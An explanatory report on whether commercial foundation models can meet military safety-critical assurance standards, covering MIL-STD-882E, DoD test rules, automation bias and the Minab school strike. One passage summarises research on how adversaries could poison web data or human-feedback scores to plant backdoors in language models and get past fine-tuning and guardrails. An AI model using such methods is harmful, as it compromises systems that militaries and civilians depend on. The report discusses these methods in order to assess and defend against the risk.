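# Whether foundation models can meet safety-critical assurance standards for military and nuclear use

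## The claim against foundation models and the meaning of assurance

A foundation model is a large model that a company trains on broad data and its customers adapt to many tasks. This report mostly concerns language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Since 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has been buying access to these products for office work, intelligence and warfighting.

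Armed forces already hold software to a special standard when its failure could kill, injure or cause comparable loss. Engineers call such functions safety-critical and require assurance before accepting them. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social consequences of AI, is the main source of the argument that this evidence cannot currently be produced for commercial foundation models. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) bases the argument on security and supply chains, and *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) bases it on the history of safety engineering. Heidy Khlaaf, the lead author of both papers, is a safety engineer and the institute's chief AI scientist. Pentagon officials and vendors have mostly answered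 that people stay in charge and that delay is dangerous.

### How developers build a foundation model

Most of the computing power goes into pretraining. Developers run enormous amounts of text through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network predicts the next fragment of a word, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve it. After enough repetitions, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. The network at this stage, before anyone adapts it to a customer, is called the base model.

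A base model makes a poor assistant, so the developer hires people to score or rank its answers, then trains it further to favour the kind of answer they preferred. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, which might be intelligence reports or doctrine for a defence customer. At deployment the vendor puts the model behind an interface and adds filters and a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that ordinary users do not see. Even this last layer can change behaviour a great deal. In the summer of 2025 Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler, and Khlaaf blamed an updated system prompt in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*.

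Engineers write the program that trains a language model, but nobody writes the model's behaviour directly. In older targeting software, a reviewer could find and test the line of code that compares a site's coordinates with a list of protected places. A language model has no such line. Whether it describes a building as a school or a barracks depends on billions of weights, which were shaped by the text that happened to be in the training data and by the preferences of the people who rated its outputs. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore treat the training data as the system's underlying specification, because it is the nearest thing to a document that sets out what the model should do, even though no one drafted it for that purpose.

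### What safety means to a safety engineer

In the target-brief example, which is invented, a headquarters uses a fine-tuned commercial model to draft 200 target briefs a day. Each brief describes a site and explains why it is a military target, and an officer reviews every one. A brief is wrong if it describes a protected site, such as a school, as a military target. The headquarters allows at most 1 brief in 10,000 to be both wrong and approved, which at 200 a day means one every 50 days, or about seven a year. This limit applies to the model and the officer together, so a wrong brief that the officer rejects does not count.

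A safety engineer calls a system safe when the risk it poses to people, the environment or valuable assets stays within what society has agreed to tolerate. Khlaaf and Myers West stress that this kind of safety always applies to a particular use. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a specific aircraft design against the airworthiness requirements for it, not vehicles in general. AI companies often use "AI safety" to mean either alignment, the effort to make a model pursue the goals its makers intend, or capability testing, which checks, for instance, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. A model might do well on both and still fail the invented headquarters by describing a school as an ammunition store because a ten-year-old report did. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that capability tests can do some good when people apply systematic safety thinking to them, but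 they object to using these tests in place of an assessment of the use itself.

Verification means showing that a system meets its specified requirements. In the example, this would take evidence that no more than 1 in 10,000 briefs is both wrong and approved. Validation means showing that a system does what its users need in the conditions where they use it. A system can pass verification and still fail validation, for instance if the testers used clear, recent reports in English but the headquarters works from hurried translations of Arabic. Traceability is a documented link from every requirement, component and data source to its origin and its evidence. With good traceability, an investigator who finds a wrong brief can work back through the records to the data and the people that shaped the model.

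Engineers assemble this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting. The argument needs a threshold for acceptable safety. One scale from civil standards is the safety integrity level (SIL), a band that limits how often a safety function may fail. At SIL 1 the function may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 of the times someone needs it, and at SIL 4, the strictest band, between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000. The invented headquarters' limit falls on the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. This comparison is only a loose guide to how demanding the limit is, since engineers devised the bands for equipment such as emergency shutdown systems. The dispute is partly about who should choose the threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West follow Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that in a democracy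 the technologist's role ends with quantifying the risk.

### The claim and the replies

In October 2024 Khlaaf and colleagues argued that commercial foundation models lack the traceability that military and safety-critical systems require. Buyers cannot trace the scraped text or the raters' work to its source, so they cannot rule out interference. Khlaaf and colleagues describe how an adversary could plant material on web pages that dataset builders are sure to collect, or feed bad scores into the human-feedback stage. Either method could create a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. They argue that adding defence data afterwards does not solve the problem, because attackers can get round fine-tuning and guardrails, and conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial models. In April 2025 Khlaaf and Myers West added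 that AI developers had replaced verification and validation against a stated use with general benchmarks and "red-teaming" (probing a model for harmful outputs). In doing so, they argued, developers had taken over a decision about acceptable deaths that belongs to democratic institutions. The AI Now Institute has argued for a moratorium on military uses of AI until rigorous evidence supports them.

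Some parts of this claim will become outdated sooner than others. Accuracy can improve with each generation of models, and both papers' assertion that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data was sweeping even when it was made. Better accuracy, however, would not supply missing records. Khlaaf and colleagues grant that a state might build its own military-only model because of the traceability problem, but such a model would still make mistakes and leak training data to people able to query it. Their evidence of harm also needs careful reading. They cite Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that helped to select targets in Gaza. Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* gives the impression that Lavender, which has a reported error rate near 10 percent, is a foundation model, but Khlaaf and colleagues state plainly that it is not. Lavender is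 evidence of how much error commanders will accept from a system. The 2025 paper has a closer case, the Israeli military's use of foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications when identifying targets, despite the models' poor accuracy in Arabic.

Officials and vendors respond first that people make the decisions. The War Department speaks of AI that will "augment warfighter decision-making". OpenAI's July 2026 principles, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), give companies the role of helping to inform such decisions, and the company says its Pentagon contracts forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions. Vendors also say their models compare well with others. Anthropic told DefenseScoop in August 2025 that on public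 leaderboards its models were the best at resisting manipulation and the least likely to fabricate, and that it was certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. An official quoted in Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) also argues for speed, saying the department should field new tools faster than its adversaries can adapt.

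These replies mostly fail to address traceability. A leaderboard ranks models against each other and a management certificate covers the company's procedures, but neither shows a buyer where the data came from. The appeal to human control is stronger, because an officer who caught every wrong brief would make the model's errors harmless. But then the assurance has to cover the officer too, which means measuring how many wrong briefs an officer catches among 200 a day. The Pentagon has begun to ask about records. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that contract guidance of October 2026 lets the department's buyers seek information about a model's training and evaluations, although the guidance is aimed at factual accuracy and ideological neutrality in the answers, not at safety in the engineering sense.

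### What the Pentagon has deployed

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. When DefenseScoop asked how the office had checked that the models were fit for defence use, an official answered that the department would assess opportunities and risks as part of the prototyping, and declined to add anything. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had led the Pentagon's earlier AI centre, thought this was a missed chance to discuss test and evaluation. He did not object to experiments, but for operational use he wanted the companies' own test results and a government able to run its own tests. Khlaaf remarked that such testing normally takes far longer than these awards had taken.

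In December 2025 the War Department opened GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial models to more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. Google's Gemini for Government came first. Two months later the portal had passed one million users, according to the department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*.

On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), the agreements cover Impact Level 6, where the department keeps information classified as secret, and Impact Level 7, a partly informal label for networks that hold its most sensitive material. Some of the eight had not yet finalized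 their contracts that day, and the department gave no dates or sums, so the announcement is better evidence of permission than of use. Claude, however, was already running on classified networks inside the Maven toolkit, software from the contractor Palantir that brings intelligence together for commanders and targeting staff. Claude's developer, Anthropic, was missing from the May list because of a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use.

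On 31 August 2026 ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government joined Gemini on GenAI.mil. The department has cleared both for controlled unclassified information, and MeriTalk put the portal's users at more than 1.7 million. Officials listed ordinary purposes such as planning, policy, logistics and market research. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT Mil keeps data within its own environment and does not use it for training. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* presented the three models as a way to get a first, second and third opinion. That is sensible up to a point, but models trained on much the same web text may well share mistakes.

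Ten days later Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 percent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, and that all the Maven work had moved months before. He said that Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael argues for having several models so that no single vendor can hold the department back. An assessor would be less happy with that flexibility, because a replacement model is a new component with its own training data and faults, and test results for the old one do not carry over.

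By November 2026, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, was reporting that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* gives this figure, which measures time but not errors. The same month, the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* quotes its head, Cameron Stanley, as saying that it had "moved beyond experimental prototypes". In August 2025, the department had promised to assess the risks during prototyping.

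The U.S. Government Accountability Office reviewed ten military and intelligence AI projects and found that automatic target recognition was the main priority, according to a Russian-language news summary, Report's *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026). The summary mentions a large language model only once, as the interface to a cyber operations system, so it does not show language models picking targets. Most GenAI.mil users presumably do work even further removed from targeting. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop in 2025 that office use still matters because small fabrications in routine documents can accumulate and reach intelligence or command decisions, but she cited no recorded case of this.

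## Deciding whether a decision-support use is safety-critical

Safety applies to a particular use of a model, so an assessor has to classify each use separately. Decision-support uses are hard to classify because the software informs or recommends while a person formally decides, and a vendor can argue that this person is responsible for safety.

### Severity, control and rigour

The US military's general method for such questions is in MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which covers hardware and software from design to disposal. Its definition of software includes commercial off-the-shelf products, according to tutorial slides from the National Defense Industrial Association, so a model isn't exempt just because its vendor made it for the general public. Contractors have to follow the standard only when a contract requires it, but an assessor may still use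 the method for a purchase whose contract doesn't mention it.

Edition E still appears to be the current one. A safety supplement issued on 1 May by the Department of the Air Force (2026) still refers to it. AcqNotes, a defence acquisition reference site, dates edition E to 27 September 2023, when the department issued a first set of changes, and says that engineers must assess hazards from AI and autonomy as part of the same process. By 2024 a working group had found 62 gaps in edition E, and NDIA slides from that year outline a tentative plan for an edition F, followed by a G.

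For most equipment, engineers rate a hazard by the severity and probability of the possible mishap. They can use records of similar valves to estimate how often a valve will stick. They have no comparable records for software, because one program's failures are a poor guide to another's. The standard therefore replaces probability with control, meaning how much the software can do before a person or another system can stop it.

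Mishaps have four severity levels. A catastrophic mishap causes death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one causes permanent partial disability, puts at least three people in hospital or costs at least $1 million. A marginal one causes someone to miss at least a day of work, and a negligible one causes no missed workdays. The NDIA tutorial defines "safety-critical" as anything whose mishap would be catastrophic or critical, regardless of how much control the software has. The degree of control affects how much checking the software needs, which engineers read off this table as an index from 1, the most demanding, to 5.

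| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment and leaves no chance to intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information on which someone must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, or produces safety-critical information for critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
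| 4. Influential | Produces safety-related information that an operator uses in deciding, although the operator need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls anything hazardous nor supplies safety-significant information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index then sets the level of rigour, which is the depth of analysis and testing required. A project that skips this work must record the resulting risk, and someone with the right authority must accept it.

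| Index | Work required | Risk on record if the work is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, with in-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, with in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None | None |

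### Where software that only informs falls

In the invented target-brief example, a wrong brief could send a missile into a school, so the severity is catastrophic and the function is safety-critical whatever the reviewing officer does. The vendor's best argument is that the model belongs in control category 4, because the officer uses the brief to decide and no missile flies if the officer does nothing. The vendor cannot claim category 5, because a target brief is plainly safety-significant information. Category 4 gives an index of 3, which still requires analysis of the model's requirements and architecture as well as in-depth safety testing. A leaderboard ranking would therefore not be enough, even on the reading most favorable to the vendor.

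There is a good case for a stricter reading. Choosing what to bomb is a critical decision, and category 3 covers information for critical decisions. But that category assumes several independent safeguards, and the invented headquarters has only one officer. A careful assessor would therefore use at least index 2, and would ask what the officer can check before giving any credit for the review.

The standard defines a mishap as an event that results in unintentional death or injury, and it does not limit whose death counts, so the definition could include a mistaken strike. A sceptic could still object that the standard is about accidents, because its foreword is mostly about protecting personnel, defence property and the environment, and commanders usually treat mistaken strikes as a matter for the law of war. But the law of war does not settle how much testing the software needed before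 anyone relied on it, which the standard's method addresses.

### The argument from weapon rules

DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, gives sponsors of decision support a stronger case. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, and it still counts as semi-autonomous if software finds the targets, points them out to the operator and prioritizes them. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive also requires realistic testing of both kinds of weapon, but it does not cover systems that are not weapons.

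A program that writes briefs does not carry a warhead or release a weapon, so its sponsors can plausibly argue from the directive's text that the senior review and testing rules do not apply to it. OpenAI's ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons has much the same scope, and does not cover an officer who approves 200 drafted target briefs a day.

The objection is that the hazard depends on what people do with the output. If a model proposes targets and an officer approves nearly all of them after a glance, the result is close to an autonomous weapon with a short delay. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and an officer can sign an approval without exercising that judgment. Sponsors can fairly answer that nearly everything in a headquarters informs decisions, including maps and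 email, and that a rule covering all of it would be useless. But bad information has led to deaths without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had mislocated the intended target and the databases that should have caught the mistake did not show the embassy's new address. The military standard addresses the sponsors' concern by grading what informs decisions, and most of what passes through a headquarters would land at index 4 or 5.

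An assessor can accept the vendor's reading of Directive 3000.09 in full and still classify the target-brief model as safety-critical, because the directive is about who selects the target and the safety standard is about what happens if the software is wrong.

### How well people check a machine

Much then depends on the officer. Psychologists have studied people in that position for decades, and they call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking automation bias. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students performed a simulated flight task. Some had a usually accurate computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. When the computer failed to flag an event, these students responded correctly 59 percent of the time, against 97 percent for students who watched the instruments unaided.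 When it recommended the wrong action, they followed its advice about two times in three, although correct readings were available.

Wrong suggestions mislead experts less than novices, but they still make experts much less accurate. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right grade about 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80 and 20 percent.

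Language models seem to produce the same effect. In a 2025 preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues had 44 doctors in Pakistan work through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. They randomly assigned the doctors to receive either sound advice throughout or advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored about 85 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and the second about 73 percent. All the doctors had taken a course in using AI, so a training requirement alone may not fix the problem.

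The evidence from military settings is thinner. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too heavily, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public with no training in the task. Evidence about soldiers under real pressure comes from 2003, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Defense Science Board task force later found that the system ran largely on automatic and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software.

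None of these studies tested officers reviewing a language model's target briefs, so they do not show how often an officer would catch the invented headquarters. An officer may do better than the students because he has more training and far more reason to care. But the radiologists saw a wrong suggestion in about one of every four images, and an officer who sees one wrong brief in a thousand has much less to keep him alert. Still, the findings make it unreasonable to assume a high catch rate without measuring it.

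### Claude and Maven in the Iran campaign

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began striking Iran, and American targeting staff used Maven, which included Claude. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for the strikes. The justifications deserve at least as much attention as the ranking, because a reviewer would normally read them to check whether a target is lawful, and here the software that helped propose the target also wrote the argument for it.

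Reports differ on how many targets the software suggested. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that in the first 24 hours the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If the Post's figures are right, many of the targets hit must have come from elsewhere, most likely from lists that analysts had prepared long before the war.

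A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that is not the review time per target, because many people work at once and some targets are reviewed in advance. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials described a human check in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike on a target chosen beforehand. To work out review time from the volume, an assessor would need to know how many reviewers there were and how long each target was with a reviewer. The number of rejections would be even more useful. If reviewers rejected none of several hundred suggestions, either the software was extraordinarily good or nobody was really checking it.

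The Pentagon has confirmed Maven's part in general terms. Cameron Stanley, its AI chief, told a Palantir conference on 12 March that Maven had combined radar, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. The account of Claude's specific role comes from press reports, but Emil Michael's statement in September that all the Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models confirms that some of it had run on them.

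### What inquiries found about the Minab school

On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report, puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. The building had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images dates the wall between the school and the compound to some time from 2013 to 2016. The school had a website, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying The Washington Post's reporting, notes that a play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017.

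Most accounts agree that the military was working from an old record. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that, within weeks, people who knew the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises a later Bloomberg investigation, adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but had recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

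There were other chances to catch the mistake. Three sources told CNN in July that the target-development platform had displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officers had ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Harici, a Turkish outlet, adds that a senior officer had to approve each target before it joined the strike list. People overrode a correct warning, which is the opposite of automation bias and shows that a human check can fail when people trust a machine too little as well as too much.

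Bloomberg's sources say that Pentagon investigators identified over-reliance on artificial intelligence as a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The New Indian Express cautions that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. The Pentagon has not released its report and says the inquiry is continuing, although officials told Bloomberg that the work had been nearly complete for several months.

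The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reached a harsher conclusion on different grounds, calling the attack a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's finding that American forces acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, failed to verify it adequately and were reckless about the risk to civilians. The mission's reported reasoning concerns verification and does not involve AI.

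Others have gone beyond what the inquiries support. Critics of the campaign blamed over-reliance on AI for civilian deaths in general well before anyone had reported an official finding to that effect. In March, months before Bloomberg's account of the investigation appeared, Albergotti's sources instead blamed human analysts and said AI would be unlikely to make this error, since an internet search could have revealed the school. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is probably true, but it doesn't establish how much that person relied on Maven.

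The accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. An old database record would explain how the school became a target, and over-reliance on AI would help explain why nobody removed it. It is less clear which AI was involved, because the accounts attribute the recommendation to Maven, which contains image-recognition software and much else besides Claude. Minab is therefore weak evidence that a language model's mistake killed children. It is much stronger evidence on whether decision support should be classified as safety-critical, because everyone involved could say that the software only informed a decision, and the strike still had to pass several human checks.

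### The arithmetic of three minutes

The share of briefs that are both wrong and approved equals the model's error rate multiplied by the share of wrong briefs that the officer misses. Suppose the invented headquarters' model gets 1 brief in 1,000 wrong. An officer who catches 9 in 10 wrong briefs lets through 1 brief in 10,000, which just meets the limit. An officer who catches 5 in 10 lets through 1 in 2,000, five times the limit.

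| Briefs the model gets wrong | Wrong briefs the officer catches | Wrong and approved | At 200 briefs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | One every 50 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 in 10 | 1 in 2,000 | One every 10 days |
| 1 in 100 | 9 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | One every 5 days |
| 1 in 100 | 99 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | One every 50 days |

The model is the same in the first two rows, so the headquarters cannot find out which row it is in by testing the model alone. Engineers who trace accidents back through the failures that could cause them often avoid this problem by assuming that the software always fails, according to NDIA slides on the method. The officer would then have to catch all but 1 in 10,000 wrong briefs unaided, and the research on automation bias gives no reason to think a person could.

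An officer who checks 200 briefs in a ten-hour shift has three minutes for each. That is enough time to read a brief and notice that it contradicts itself, but not to find a recent satellite image, compare it with an older one and look the place up elsewhere. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, 200 briefs a day need 50 hours of work, or five officers, and the headquarters may have bought the model to avoid employing that many.

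More time and more officers help only if the checks are independent of the model's mistakes. Suppose half the wrong briefs in the example rest on an out-of-date database entry, and the officer checks each brief against the same database. He might catch all the other errors but miss these, so his catch rate would be 5 in 10. A second officer using the same database would miss them too. The reports on Minab describe this kind of failure, in which reviewers working from an old record had little reason to doubt the target.

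The measured catch rate can mislead in a similar way. If the headquarters tests its officers with obvious planted errors, they may catch 9 in 10 of them but do much worse on a fluent brief that cites a real but outdated report. The planted errors have to resemble those the model and its data actually produce, and be rare enough that the officers are not expecting them.

An assessor can also choose between the categories in the military standard this way. If the officer has a separate source, enough time and a measured record of rejecting bad briefs, the review is a real safeguard, and the assessor can defend classifying the invented model at index 2. If the headquarters can show only that an officer clicks "approve", the assessor should give the review no credit and classify the model at index 1, as though it chose the targets itself.

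## Finding the rules that apply to a generative model

The 2012 military safety standard sets how much analysis and testing a safety-critical use needs, but it predates ChatGPT by ten years. Foundation models are generative, meaning they produce new text, images or code, whereas older AI mostly sorted inputs into fixed categories. Defence ministries have since issued separate guidance for AI. For each document, an assessor needs to know whether it still applies, whether it is binding, whether it covers generative models and what evidence it requires.

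A document's title is a poor guide to whether it is binding, and on whom. Slides from CSIAC (2025), an information centre that serves the Pentagon, distinguish instructions and manuals, which set out what testers must do, from guidebooks, which explain how to do it. A memorandum is binding on the people its signatory commands, while a task force's report is not binding on anyone.

### The testing manual that excludes generative AI

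The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, comes closest to what an assessor wants. The department's components must follow it when they put AI-enabled and autonomous systems through operational testing, in which typical users try a system under realistic conditions.

A safety engineer would welcome its requirements. A programme needs a data plan that records the pedigree and history of the training data. Testers must keep an independent test set with no items from the training data, hide it from the developers and allow for faulty inputs in it. They must also evaluate the model together with the people who use it and work out the consequences of its errors. In the hypothetical target-brief example, the testers would choose sites that were not in the training data, include some stale reports, and count how often the model and the officer together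 approved a protected site.

None of this applies to the invented headquarters, because the manual excludes "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". It focuses on supervised learning, where developers train a model on labelled examples, such as photographs marked "tank" or "truck". The department promises to extend the manual when test procedures for the excluded types mature.

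There is a decent case for the exclusion. The Department of Defense's testing office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that the methods and tools for assessing AI are "still emerging". Requiring testers to score a written brief like a photo label would produce precise figures that meant very little. But the exclusion has the odd result that software that labels a vehicle in a photograph must meet stricter AI-specific rules than software that writes the justification for bombing it.

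The exclusion does not exempt a generative model from all testing. The parent rule, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), covers operational testing of systems and services the department acquires, and a companion manual covers software in general. If the invented headquarters bought its target-brief tool through the normal acquisition system, those general rules would still apply. If its staff began drafting briefs on a portal the department had bought for office work, the rules might never apply, because nobody would have bought a targeting system.

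The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives practical help with testing during development. It is guidance, so programme managers are not required to follow it.

### Task Force Lima and the toolkits

The Pentagon's advice specific to generative AI began with Task Force Lima, which the deputy secretary of defense set up in August 2023 inside the CDAO, the department's AI office. The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) lists fabricated answers, security weaknesses, a lack of explainability and "limited test and evaluation techniques" as current problems. It also urges leaders to deploy generative AI only where it is well suited, and to make sure users understand its limits before deploying it in safety-critical or security-critical work. This condition on safety-critical use is fairly soft, because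 the task force did not specify what evidence would show that users understood.

Task Force Lima recommended its own closure and handed its unfinished work to existing offices. The CDAO kept the job of finding new test methods, in coordination with the Pentagon's operational test director. The department closed the task force in December 2024 and, according to the CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, created a cell with the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces. The cell is meant to speed up and scale deployment, and it runs pilots in the areas Lima picked out. This partly continues Lima's work, since the task force's first objective was to accelerate promising projects.

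The same month, the department added a supplement for generative AI to its Responsible AI Toolkit of November 2023. The CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes a set of assessments for project leaders, arranged by stage of a product's life, with 33 additional tools for the risks of generative AI. One is a prescreening guide that helps a team decide whether generative AI is the right technology for its task. The guide could help an assessor with the target-brief example, but the CDAO calls the toolkit a "technical resource", so teams are not required to use it.

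### What Washington withdrew and what it ordered

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, with a framework for managing the risks. The framework required agencies to test high-impact uses of AI in realistic conditions and have them independently evaluated. It was the closest American equivalent to a general safety rule for generative AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The text does not name the framework, but the framework is the document that best fits that phrase, so an assessor in December 2026 should treat it as withdrawn.

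Between the two, the Pentagon changed its own approach. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued its AI Acceleration Strategy, a memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth to senior officials and commanders. Four of its provisions matter to an assessor.

The best known is the 30-day rule. Hegseth told the CDAO to arrange deliveries from vendors so that the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models. Read strictly, the rule requires the department to be able to deploy new models that quickly, but it does not oblige any particular headquarters to replace the model behind its target briefs, though commentators often describe it as an order to adopt every new model within a month. The rule still creates pressure to update quickly. The invented headquarters produces 6,000 briefs in 30 days, fewer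 than the 10,000 in which it tolerates one approved error, so a month of live use would provide little evidence of whether a new model met the limit.

The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. The list of "blockers" to eliminate includes certification as well as test and evaluation. Manuals, instructions and military standards are not statutes, so in principle the board can waive most of the rules an assessor would rely on. It cannot waive the operational testing that Congress requires by law for major weapons programmes, but a software subscription for drafting briefs is unlikely to count as one.

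Hegseth then ordered contract officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. The aim was to stop vendors from restricting lawful military applications. But a manufacturer's limits on use are also safety information, like the maximum load on a crane. Without them, the buyer has to define the model's intended use before anyone can validate the model against it.

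The generative AI toolkit probably remains in force after the June rescission because it implements a departmental memo, not NSM-25. But the CDAO had to bring all existing AI guidance, including the toolkit, into line with the strategy, so an assessor should check that their copy is current.

Assurance is one of the four pillars of Memorandum 11, although *Speed Over Caution* (*Small Wars Journal*, 2026) called the memorandum a move from governance first to adoption first. The White House tells agencies to make frontier models broadly available "without delay", but the AI that national security agencies adopt must also be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the agencies must carry out testing, evaluation, validation and verification. They must also ensure that no company can materially change a system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.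 That clause is mainly about vendors cutting off access, but it gives an assessor a reason to insist that the invented headquarters' vendor cannot replace the model without telling anyone.

The president issued these instructions, so a departmental board could hardly waive them. Their weakness is that they are general. The White House defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", and leaves others to set the requirement, the conditions and the tolerable rate of failure.

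The White House gave the Secretary of War, working through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI. The memorandum makes no office responsible for judging individual systems. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks is therefore only partly right that the memorandum makes no office responsible for assurance. The commentary also attributes the one-month deployment rule to the memorandum, but the rule comes from the January strategy.

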